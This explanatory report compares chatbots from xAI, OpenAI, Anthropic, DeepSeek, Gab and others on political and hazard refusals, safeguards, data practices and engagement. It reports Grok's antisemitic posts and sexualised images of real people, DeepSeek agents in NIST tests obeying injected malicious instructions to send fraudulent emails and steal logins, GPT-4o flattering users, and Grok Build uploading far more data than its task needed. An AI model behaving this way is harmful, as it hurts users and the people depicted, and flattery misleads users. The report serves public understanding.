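If the limits on engagement follow from the state's ideology, they are a counter-example to the idea that a chatbot's values don't affect its commercial behaviour. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares the draft with laws in New York and California, gives some support to this reading. 辛, a researcher at Fudan University, argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what relationship they want with it and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. One article of the final rules bans both violations of core socialist values and addictive flattery.

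But politicians in many countries would worry about lonely children, whether or not they held socialist values. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. China had also regulated how apps hold users' attention before it had rules for chatbots. Since March 2022, apps that recommend content have had to let users turn off personalised recommendations and offer a mode for minors that limits their time, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the country's AI law. Those rules also cover short videos and online shopping.

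Ideology probably influenced how far the government was willing to go, especially for adults, but concern about addiction could have produced much the same rules without it. Either way, the state that dictates what chatbots may say has also restricted how some of them may hold people's attention, though this exception is limited to companion services in China.

State alignment also differs from what Gab or Gloo does, because nobody chose these restrictions to attract customers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent face the same rules, so a user in Shanghai can't get better legally required protection, or escape the reminders, by switching between them. A common rule may make restraint easier, since no company loses users to a domestic rival by complying.

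Companies have some discretion over how strictly to apply the values the state imposes. The Chinese chatbots in Pan and Xu's study refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, depending on the model. In the newer experiment, Doubao was the only model that sometimes refused even to classify a request. A Chinese company could let its chatbot speak a little more freely than a competitor's, but would find it very hard to advertise this.

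The two sets of rules affect users abroad very differently. The companion rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), thinks they are unlikely to apply to providers based elsewhere. A developer in São Paulo could build a virtual girlfriend on Qwen's open weights without adding time reminders, but it might still refuse to help organise a petition in Beijing.

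## Does an "uncensored" chatbot also have weaker safeguards?

People who complain that a chatbot is censored may mean that it wouldn't argue against immigration or that it wouldn't help them hurt somebody. The first is a political refusal, where a chatbot declines to voice or discuss a political view. The second is a hazard refusal, where it declines to help with violence, sexual abuse, weapons or self-harm.

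The topic of a request doesn't determine whether refusing it is a political refusal or a hazard refusal. Kimi's refusal to help organise a petition in Beijing is political. A refusal to help rig an election is a hazard refusal, even though elections are political. Hate speech is harder to classify. Praise for Hitler doesn't give anyone a weapon, but few people who want a franker chatbot want it to praise Hitler.

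Several mainstream companies offer chatbots that discuss politics freely and still refuse to help with dangerous things. In 2025 and early 2026, xAI offered that political freedom with much weaker protection against abuse.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

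xAI responded the same day that it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That sounds like a filter between the model and the social network, which Grok evidently either lacked or had in a much weaker form until then.

At the end of the week, xAI gave a fuller explanation and apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally restored old instructions, according to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site. xAI said the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI also published the instructions it held responsible, which told Grok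 not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging.

The sudden start fits xAI's account, but it explains only what triggered the posts. A chatbot with good safeguards should be able to follow an instruction to be blunt without praising Hitler. The posts also did not reflect a consistently far-right model, since Americans who judged Grok's answers later that summer still thought they leaned left. xAI had loosened its control over what Grok would say without giving it a dependable outlook.

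One of the three instructions was a non-political request for engaging replies. xAI said it helped push Grok into agreeing with extremists.

### Sexualised images of real people

The second incident clearly involved hazard refusals. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, or put them in sexual poses. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that Grok generated at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, scaled up from a sample.

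xAI's first remedy was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but left the tool able to make them. Musk accused the British government, which was threatening action, of looking for an excuse for censorship. He was using the vocabulary of political refusals to defend a product that had failed at hazard refusals. Later in January, X declared "zero tolerance" for sexualised deepfakes of women and children and introduced measures that it said would stop them, according to Columbia Gorge News.

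The measures did not fully work. In tests that Reuters published in early February, Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when reporters told it that the subjects had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) repeats this finding. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests, which is the best evidence that Grok's failures were not simply due to the limits of the technology.

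Two regulators opened investigations in January, and neither has reached a decision.

| Authority | What it is examining or enforcing | Position in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content | Open since 12 January, no findings yet | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
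| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open since 26 January, no decision yet | 6% of worldwide revenue |
| EU authorities, under the AI Act | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | In force since 2 December | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In October Ofcom dropped, at least for now, the parts of its case about children's access to harmful content to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case, so fixing it is not evidence that Grok's image tool has become safer. According to The News International, Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions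 on Grok.

The Commission is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features, as the law requires for changes that critically affect a platform's risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risks "seem to have materialised". Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it.

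### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The EU ban on "nudification" apps also covers AI systems that weren't designed for that purpose. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), companies may not sell an AI system in the EU without reasonable safety measures against such images. This affects Grok, which xAI sells as a general assistant. For this hazard, a provider that advertises fewer restrictions must now meet the same legal minimum as its competitors.

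Enforcement has started slowly. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones against X.

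### Gab's chatbots

In February 2024, WIRED reported that Gab had launched almost 100 chatbots, including imitations of Adolf Hitler and Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Several questioned whether the Holocaust had happened. Gab had written this doubt into the instructions of its main chatbot, Arya, whereas xAI called Grok's posts a malfunction and apologised.

Andrew Torba, Gab's chief executive, called Grok's antisemitic posts "glorious" and "true", according to an analysis in The Jerusalem Post by the Antisemitism Research Center, which is part of a campaign group. The analysis also lists posts from July 2025 in which Gab AI's account on X spread conspiracy theories about Jews, including the claim that Israel was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Antisemitic influencers promoted Gab AI as the "uncensored" alternative to Grok.

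The Center chose its examples to show how bad Gab AI could be, so they do not show how often it wrote such things. They also concern hateful speech, and a chatbot that repeats conspiracy theories might still refuse to help someone build a bomb. Gab's app now also offers GPT and Claude, which OpenAI and Anthropic trained to refuse hazardous requests. The safeguards a customer encounters may therefore depend on which model answers.

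### What independent graders found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the most recent broad comparison of companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table adds the year each company started.

| Company | Started | Overall score | Current harms | Safety framework |
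|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | F |

The "current harms" column is the most relevant to whether a chatbot refuses hazardous requests, because it covers safety tests and documented incidents. It also includes privacy and military work. The reviewers cited the mass generation of child abuse images as a reason for xAI's F, and they found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. xAI's overall rank fell from fourth to seventh between the winter and summer editions.

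These grades partly measure openness. The experts worked mainly from public information, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company with poor safeguards from one that discloses little. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire this time, though it had for every earlier edition. But limited disclosure doesn't account for the sexualised images, which anyone on X could see.

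Mistral's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that an ideological brand causes weak safeguards. The French company came last, though it does not sell its chatbot as anti-"woke".

### xAI's promises on paper

xAI's own documents separate the two kinds of refusal quite clearly. The model card for Grok 4, a technical summary from August 2025, describes a policy of refusing requests that show a clear intent to break the law, without refusing too many that are merely sensitive or controversial. It also mentions filters for weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. This is what a customer who wants frank political answers and good safeguards should hope to read.

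The company's risk management framework from the same month required Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, chiefly about biological and chemical weapons. The framework concentrated on catastrophic misuse and on losing control of a model, so xAI could have met the limit comfortably and still released an image tool that undressed children.

xAI has since updated the framework, and the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited it with some useful analysis of threats. But they found that it gives nobody defined authority to make decisions and sets up no body to oversee or audit them. No procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about release, so they judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's numbers tell customers what the company is aiming for, but they don't oblige it to delay a product that misses them.

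### US government tests of DeepSeek

The US government's standards agency, NIST, tested how well DeepSeek's 2025 models resisted misuse. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure of these models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

The agency also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, some of them sent fraudulent emails and stole login details. This weakness could hurt users who never ask for anything harmful.

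The gap is far too wide for small scoring choices to explain, although the US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad and DeepSeek has since released newer models. The 94% figure comes from deliberate attacks on the model, which would probably have refused more often if asked directly.

### Why the two might come together

Developers train both kinds of refusal in much the same way, by rewarding a model for declining certain requests, so a change to one could affect the other. Early chatbots often refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues (2023), who built a test called *XSTest*, found models that refused to explain how to "kill" a computer program. A developer who trains a model to stop refusing harmless questions could also weaken some refusals it wanted to keep.

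Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training on ordinary, harmless material can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A small company that fine-tunes a model to sound conservative, or Catholic, could therefore, without noticing, make it more willing to help with violence. The company would have to repeat its safety tests after every round of training.

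However, shared training doesn't explain Grok's two incidents well. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on instructions, not the underlying model. The sexualised images came from an image generator, which needed its own safeguards regardless of Grok's political training. Companies can also run hazard filters separately from the model, as Anthropic does, and these don't need to change when the model becomes more willing to discuss abortion.

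The brand is a better explanation for xAI. If a company tells customers that its competitors refuse too much, each of its own refusals can look like a broken promise. xAI advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator as an expansion of creative freedom, and Vergnolle concludes that the company removed guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, "edginess" and market value. But xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts and restricted the image tool once the outcry and legal risk had grown large enough, so the brand may have delayed safeguards without ruling them out.

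Safety staff also cost money, but cost can't have been what kept Grok's safety team small. The team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. An outside estimate put Grok's audience at 83.5 million monthly users late that year, which is about 28 million per person even with a team of three. If a safety specialist costs $500,000 a year, fifty would cost $25 million, less than 1% of what the chips in xAI's first data centre probably cost. Gab couldn't afford a team that size.

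The best explanation for the grades is that the lowest-scoring companies were rushing. All three companies that failed overall started in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and had to catch up with competitors that had years of experience. They have little else in common. One sells freedom from "woke" AI, one operates under Chinese censorship, and Mistral promotes its European independence. Nine companies are too few to prove anything, and newer companies may also have had less time to publish the policies that earn good grades. Meta, which is much older, got only a D- for current harms, partly because of its record on children's safety.

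xAI's safeguards seem to be weak mostly because the company rushed and gave them low priority. Its brand probably made them weaker still, because it gave the company a reason to advertise looser rules and gave its owner a ready reply to critics.

### Stricter brands and inherited safeguards

An ideological brand can also lead a company to make its chatbot refuse more requests. A church that buys a chatbot for its members will probably want it to avoid sexual content, and may prefer one that sends people in trouble to a human. Hallow, the Catholic prayer app, warns new users that its assistant is not for spiritual direction. The warning is weak protection, but it limits what the product offers to do.

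Religious chatbots that run on a mainstream company's model, such as Gospify, also inherit that company's refusals of dangerous requests. A small company that rents a model can add its own restrictions more easily than it can remove the supplier's. Safeguards may still vary between products, and nobody seems to have compared how religious chatbots respond to users who are thinking about suicide.

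Chinese models combine the two kinds of refusal in the opposite way to Grok. DeepSeek often refuses questions about Chinese politics but did badly in the American misuse tests, so being strict about politics evidently does not make a model strict about everything. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which must follow the same official doctrine, both got a C- for current harms, while DeepSeek got a D-. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Alibaba's safety test results were better than expected. What each company chose to invest in seems to matter more here than the doctrine they share.

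### Frank about politics, strict about weapons

Mainstream companies have deliberately reduced political refusals. In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In the announcement, it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions but ruled out detailed instructions for making a bomb. Two months later, Meta said its Llama 4 model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous version.

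In November 2025, Anthropic compared several companies' models on pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite political sides. By its count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 3% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.1 5% and Grok 4 almost none. Llama 4 declined 9%, well above Meta's own figure, so the results depend on the questions. In May 2025, Anthropic had also tightened Claude's protections against helping anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

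This doesn't make mainstream chatbots safe, since a chatbot can fail to refuse hazardous requests even if its maker never promised it would be uncensored. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and that in one case they allege the company removed safeguards over time. No provider in the institute's index scored above a B- for current harms.

But customers can get a chatbot that will talk about politics without accepting Grok's record. By Anthropic's figures, someone who switched from Claude to Grok in late 2025 would have avoided a refusal on about one political request in 20 or 30. A few weeks later, Grok was editing photos of strangers to undress them when users asked.

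## Do rival chatbots use their users' conversations in the same way?

xAI and OpenAI sell chatbots with different politics and very different safeguards, but both train their models on customers' chats unless the customer tells them not to. Most of their rivals do the same. The companies differ more in how easily people can refuse, how long they keep a chat and which other companies receive it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce. The provider decides whether to train on the conversation by default and how long to keep it. Four other decisions also affect what happens to it:

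- Opt-out: whether refusing training costs the user something useful, such as their chat history.
- Human review: whether employees or contractors may read it.
- Sharing with affiliates: whether other companies with the same owner receive it.
- Memory: whether the chatbot saves facts from it, such as the children's names, to use in later chats.

### Training by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined these decisions at six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team opened an account with each chatbot, gathered 28 policies, help pages and FAQs, and sorted the contents by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thinner. Its privacy policies did not mention AI training,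 so the team relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot about using conversations to improve AI models.

None of those six companies uses politics to market its chatbot. Christakis (2026), a law professor, covered a wider political range in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, which compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In February 2026 he read the companies' policies and help pages and recorded the settings and warnings that users see. He found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI trained on ordinary customers' chats by default. DeepSeek reserved the right to do so and told users they could refuse, but he found no clear explanation of how.

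Rival companies have the same reason to use their users' conversations, whatever their politics. Developers have already collected as much English text as they can from the web, according to King and colleagues, and their customers write more every day.

They also make the same exception for business customers. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), a comparison of 13 chatbots by a firm that sells privacy services, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Mistral among the companies that normally leave these customers' chats out of training. xAI promises the same. The companies can evidently do without the data when a customer has the power to insist, but an individual can't get this treatment by paying more. Even on the most expensive personal subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, chats are used for training by default.

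None of the three comparisons covers Gab or Truth Search AI, but the exception may also help their users. Perplexity supplies Truth Search AI through its API and, like OpenAI, normally excludes API traffic from training. A Gab customer who uses GPT may therefore be better protected from OpenAI's training than a ChatGPT user who has kept the default settings. It is unclear what Gab and Truth Social themselves do with the conversations.

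Whether default training counts as extraction depends on what people would choose if asked plainly. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults about health information given to chatbots. Fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, and 45% thought companies should never store it. People often say they care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests, and health information is especially sensitive. But if most users would refuse and few find the opt-out setting, companies are probably taking more data than people would knowingly give.

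### Six chatbots compared

The entries below come from the three comparisons and the companies' help pages. They date from May 2025 to July 2026, and companies change their terms often.

| Chatbot | Trains by default | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Human review | Sharing with affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Yes | A switch, with separate ones on X and in Grok's own app | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes | X and xAI share data, and xAI may share with related companies |
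| DeepSeek | Apparently | A switch | No clear period | Yes | Unclear |
| Qwen | Apparently | Send the company a request | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, within Alibaba's group |
| ChatGPT | Yes | A switch | No fixed limit; about 30 days for temporary chats | Yes | Yes, for operations |
| Claude | Yes, since 2025 | A switch | Up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Yes | Yes, for operations |
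| Gemini | Yes | A switch that also stops it saving chat history | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for reviewed chats | Yes | Yes, with other Google services |

Of the five opt-outs, Google's restricts users the most. People who want to keep their chat history have to leave on the setting that also permits training. OpenAI lets people refuse training and keep their history with no other restrictions, which Christakis considers a good benchmark.

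Opting out may not stop all training. OpenAI and xAI may still use a conversation if the user rates one of its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and with OpenAI that rating covers the entire conversation. Anthropic may use chats that its safety software has flagged to improve its safety models, even if the user has opted out. Incogni also found that none of the 13 platforms lets people withdraw data from a model that has already trained on it.

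Google is the most candid about human review. It tells Gemini users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". It separates reviewed chats from the user's account but keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google could therefore keep a copy of the divorce conversation that lacks the account details but still contains the family's story. Anthropic may keep flagged chats for two years and the scores from its safety software for seven years. xAI (2025) tells users that a limited number of staff may read their chats to improve Grok or investigate misuse, and asks them not to share personal or sensitive information.

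Memory makes chatbots' use of conversations more consequential. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, calls it an "emerging fifth boundary", because a profile built over months can be useful for training and advertising, and can be exposed in a data breach. OpenAI had turned memory on by default in ChatGPT by the time King and colleagues did their research. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos and YouTube, and Google acknowledges that it may learn about users' race, religion or health this way. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's practices are less clear.

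All three comparisons rely mainly on what companies tell the public, which can differ from what they do. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed. Musk promised to delete all the user data the company had received up to then. A researcher who had read only the company's privacy policy would probably have missed the problem.

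### Grok and X

People can use Grok inside X or through its own website and app. The two versions have separate settings, so someone who uses both has to opt out of having their conversations used for training in each one.

X may give xAI a user's public posts, profile and Grok conversations to train its models. It may use much the same information, along with the user's interests and what they engage with, to personalise Grok's answers. Users can turn off training and personalisation separately. One of X's stated reasons for training on this data is to keep Grok "politically unbiased". Grok's stated values therefore affect its data practices, but only by giving X another reason to collect data.

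The opt-out on X is also incomplete. X uses Grok to help run other features, such as recommendations, and warns that opting out does not stop Grok from learning from people's normal use of them. On Grok's own website, people who don't log in may have no way to opt out unless they are in the EU or Britain. Since January 2026, X's terms have also defined prompts and answers as user content, which the company may use "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this broad licence could weaken the narrower promise in the settings.

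All five companies in his comparison promise in some form not to sell users' data, and he considers those promises genuine. But the promises don't prevent a company from sharing data with others under the same owner. Grok's developer, xAI, bought X in March 2025 and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. X had already told users in October 2024 that outside "collaborators" could train AI on their data unless they opted out, which Morris (2024) thought could become a substantial source of revenue.

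SpaceX also owns Starlink, a satellite internet service. In January 2026 Starlink changed its privacy policy to allow AI training on customers' personal information, according to Reuters' *Musk's Starlink updates privacy policy to allow consumer data to train AI* (2026). Duong's *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally* (2026) points out that Starlink also removed its statements about not selling user data.

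None of this shows that Starlink receives anyone's Grok chats. A version of xAI's policy dated October 2026, archived by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, limits sharing with "related companies" to purposes such as customer support and technical operations. But that term now covers a satellite business as well as a social network, and users had no say in the change.

### Anthropic's change of policy

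Anthropic is a useful test of whether a company that markets itself on its principles can resist a commercial interest it shares with its rivals. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if those users had agreed or sent feedback. Christakis describes this as a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy.

In late August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on users' chats unless they turned the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing customers had until 28 September to accept the new terms on a screen that included a switch labelled "Help Improve Claude". Anyone who left it on also let Anthropic keep their data in its internal systems for up to five years instead of 30 days. The five-year period no longer applies to a conversation if the user later deletes it.

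Anthropic's principles may have influenced how it presented the change. New customers see the choice when they sign up, which makes the opt-out one of the more visible in Christakis's comparison. He also found the company unusually precise about what opting out does. But the default is now the same as at OpenAI and xAI. Even specialists find the policy confusing, and Incogni's report describes training on Claude chats as opt-out in one place and opt-in in another.

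A company's values can also lead it to keep more data. A company that takes misuse seriously needs some record of what people asked, so its commitment to safety can weaken users' privacy. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days to "support our safety work", Axios reported. It did so despite agreements with several business customers not to retain their data.

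Anthropic's change in 2025 is good evidence that an ethical brand does not guarantee that a company will keep a privacy-friendly default, even one its customers like. It is weaker evidence that principles never restrain a company commercially, because Anthropic held out longer than the other large developers and has so far kept its separate promise not to put adverts in Claude.

### Politics or the parent company?

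Defaults have converged, but the chatbots in the table still differ widely in opt-outs, retention and sharing. Incogni's ranking is the best place to look for a pattern because it covers four Chinese chatbots, Grok and several mainstream ones. Incogni collected the data between 15 June and 6 July 2026 and scored each chatbot on 11 criteria, with more points for greater risk. A chatbot could get up to 9 points for how the company uses conversations, 8 for poor transparency and 6 for the other data the company collects and shares.

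Vibe, from the French company Mistral, and ChatGPT did best, with about 12 points out of a possible 23 (lower is better). Grok, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen scored around 14, and Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Kimi did worst, with 16 or more. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so a company can evidently have poor safeguards and relatively good privacy terms.

The individual findings are more useful than the ranking. The totals deserve some scepticism because Incogni chose the weights and stands to gain when people worry about their data. Z.ai, for instance, had one of the better scores for its use of conversations, although Incogni found no working way for users to opt out of training.

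The Chinese chatbots treat users' data differently even though their makers must all respect the same official doctrine, which suggests that outlook doesn't determine how companies treat data. DeepSeek has a simple switch, Alibaba requires a request, and Kimi's users have to email the company and verify their identity. Kimi scored more than 7 out of 9 for its use of conversations, far worse than DeepSeek's 4 or so. Grok also has little in common with the Chinese models here. Its simple switch and its rule about feedback buttons are very similar to ChatGPT's.

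Incogni's results only partly fit its explanation that the largest platforms are the most invasive. ChatGPT had about 64% of worldwide chatbot web traffic in January 2026, according to figures Christakis cites, but it ranked second best. Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, is far smaller than Microsoft or Meta but did about as badly.

The range of products a company sells is a better explanation, at least for sharing. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon routinely combine what people tell a chatbot with their searches, purchases or social media activity, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). Microsoft also buys information from data brokers, which it could add to what it knows about someone who uses only Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other products to draw data from. But part of the gap may come from how companies write their policies. Microsoft and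 Meta each cover dozens of products in one document, and Incogni acknowledges that this may overstate what their chatbots collect.

Grok and Gemini support this explanation. Christakis identifies them as the two chatbots in his comparison whose owners have built them into a wider set of services. Musk markets Grok as an alternative to chatbots like Google's, but his company and Google both run large online services that hold a lot of information about their users, and both connect their chatbots to that information.

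Opt-outs seem to follow a different pattern. Nine of Incogni's 13 platforms have a simple switch, though Gemini's has a drawback. The four without one, Qwen, Kimi, Z.ai and Meta AI, are also the only ones without separate privacy information for users in the EU. Three of the four are Chinese, but official policy is very unlikely to be the reason they make opting out difficult for people abroad, since China's own safety standard recommends an easy opt-out.

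European law may be a better explanation. Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek within 72 hours of its Italian launch in early 2025, and regulators in more than a dozen other European jurisdictions opened investigations. In February 2026 Christakis still could not find a clear way to refuse training, but by that summer Incogni had found a simple switch for doing so. The timing doesn't prove that regulators caused the change, and Meta doesn't fit this explanation well, because European authorities have pursued it for years. Still, a company that has to satisfy European regulators has a reason to build an opt-out, whatever its chatbot's politics.

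A chatbot's home country matters more for who can demand the data. Providers everywhere have to comply with lawful requests from the authorities. Courts in the United States and the EU generally have some oversight of these requests, and companies can often challenge them or publish how many they receive. Incogni notes that China has no independent judicial review or public reporting of such requests. A person who asks DeepSeek or Qwen about Chinese politics may therefore be taking a risk that privacy settings don't reduce. They could avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computer, but most people lack both the hardware and the skill to run one as good as the app's.

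## Do rival chatbots compete for attention in the same way?

Companies must publish privacy policies but rarely have to disclose how much of their users' time they hope to get, so outsiders learn about engagement from leaks, product features and experiments on how chatbots behave.

A company can make engagement a target and judge each new version partly by whether people stay longer or come back sooner. It can build features that give people a reason to return, such as memory, notifications, offers of further help at the end of an answer, and characters to befriend. It can also make a chatbot more engaging through training, possibly without meaning to.

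Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, explains how training can teach a chatbot to agree with its users. The developer trains a second model to predict how people will rank competing answers, then trains the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites research in which human raters, and models trained on their choices, often rated sycophantic answers above truthful corrections.

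Sycophancy alone therefore doesn't prove that a company wants more of its users' time. Evidence of that intent has to come from what the company planned or built.

### What companies have aimed for

The strongest evidence of intent concerns xAI. In early 2026, The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that Musk had repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. It linked this push to xAI's decisions to release sexualised companions and loosen its rules on sexual material despite internal warnings. According to The Independent, the story drew on leaked documents and at least seven anonymous former employees of X or xAI. Former employees may have grievances, and only two people described the metric. But the story dated Musk's pressure on staff to around May and June 2025, and the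 products xAI released that July fit their account.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI, facing tougher competition, also had a growth target, which was to raise ChatGPT's daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That target rewards frequent visits rather than long ones, and OpenAI could have met it by making ChatGPT more useful.

Much less is known about the targets at Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies may care less about engagement, or fewer of their employees may have talked to reporters.

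### Grok's companions and the nearest features elsewhere

xAI released its first two companions, animated characters that talk with the user, in July 2025. The more popular one was Ani, drawn as a young woman in the style of Japanese anime. xAI's instructions described the character as "codependent" and told it to take the initiative sexually, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. Ani would become more explicit after a certain level of engagement, so users could unlock sexual content by spending time with it. MediaPost adds that the release increased Grok's user numbers and X's premium subscriptions.

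The newsletter Big Technology argues that xAI built such features for its mostly male audience. It cites estimates that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male, compared with about half of ChatGPT's. But 78% of Claude's weekly users were also male, and Anthropic has released nothing like Ani, so the audience can't be the whole explanation.

Meta comes closest among the large American companies. It lets people create characters and chat with them on Instagram and Messenger. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training these characters to message users first. A character could follow up within 14 days if the user had sent it at least five messages, and had to stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. Alibaba and ByteDance also offered custom companions but withdrew them ahead of China's new rules on emotional dependence.

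ChatGPT's features are milder. It remembers facts about people, often ends answers by offering to do more, and since September 2025 has offered some subscribers Pulse, which prepares updates overnight. These updates may save someone time, for example with a reminder about a train strike, and they involve no pretense that the chatbot misses the user. Text With Jesus, which offers voicemails from biblical figures, is closer to Ani in this respect than ChatGPT is.

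### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a trial had seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The New York Times later reported that people in the trial were more likely to come back every day.

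OpenAI probably didn't intend to build a chatbot that flatters people, but it had both a warning and a favourable usage figure, and it trusted the figure. The quick withdrawal shows that bad publicity can outweigh such figures, at least when the flattery is obvious enough to make people laugh.

Some customers protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the cooler GPT-5 that August, because they wanted the old model's warmth back. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

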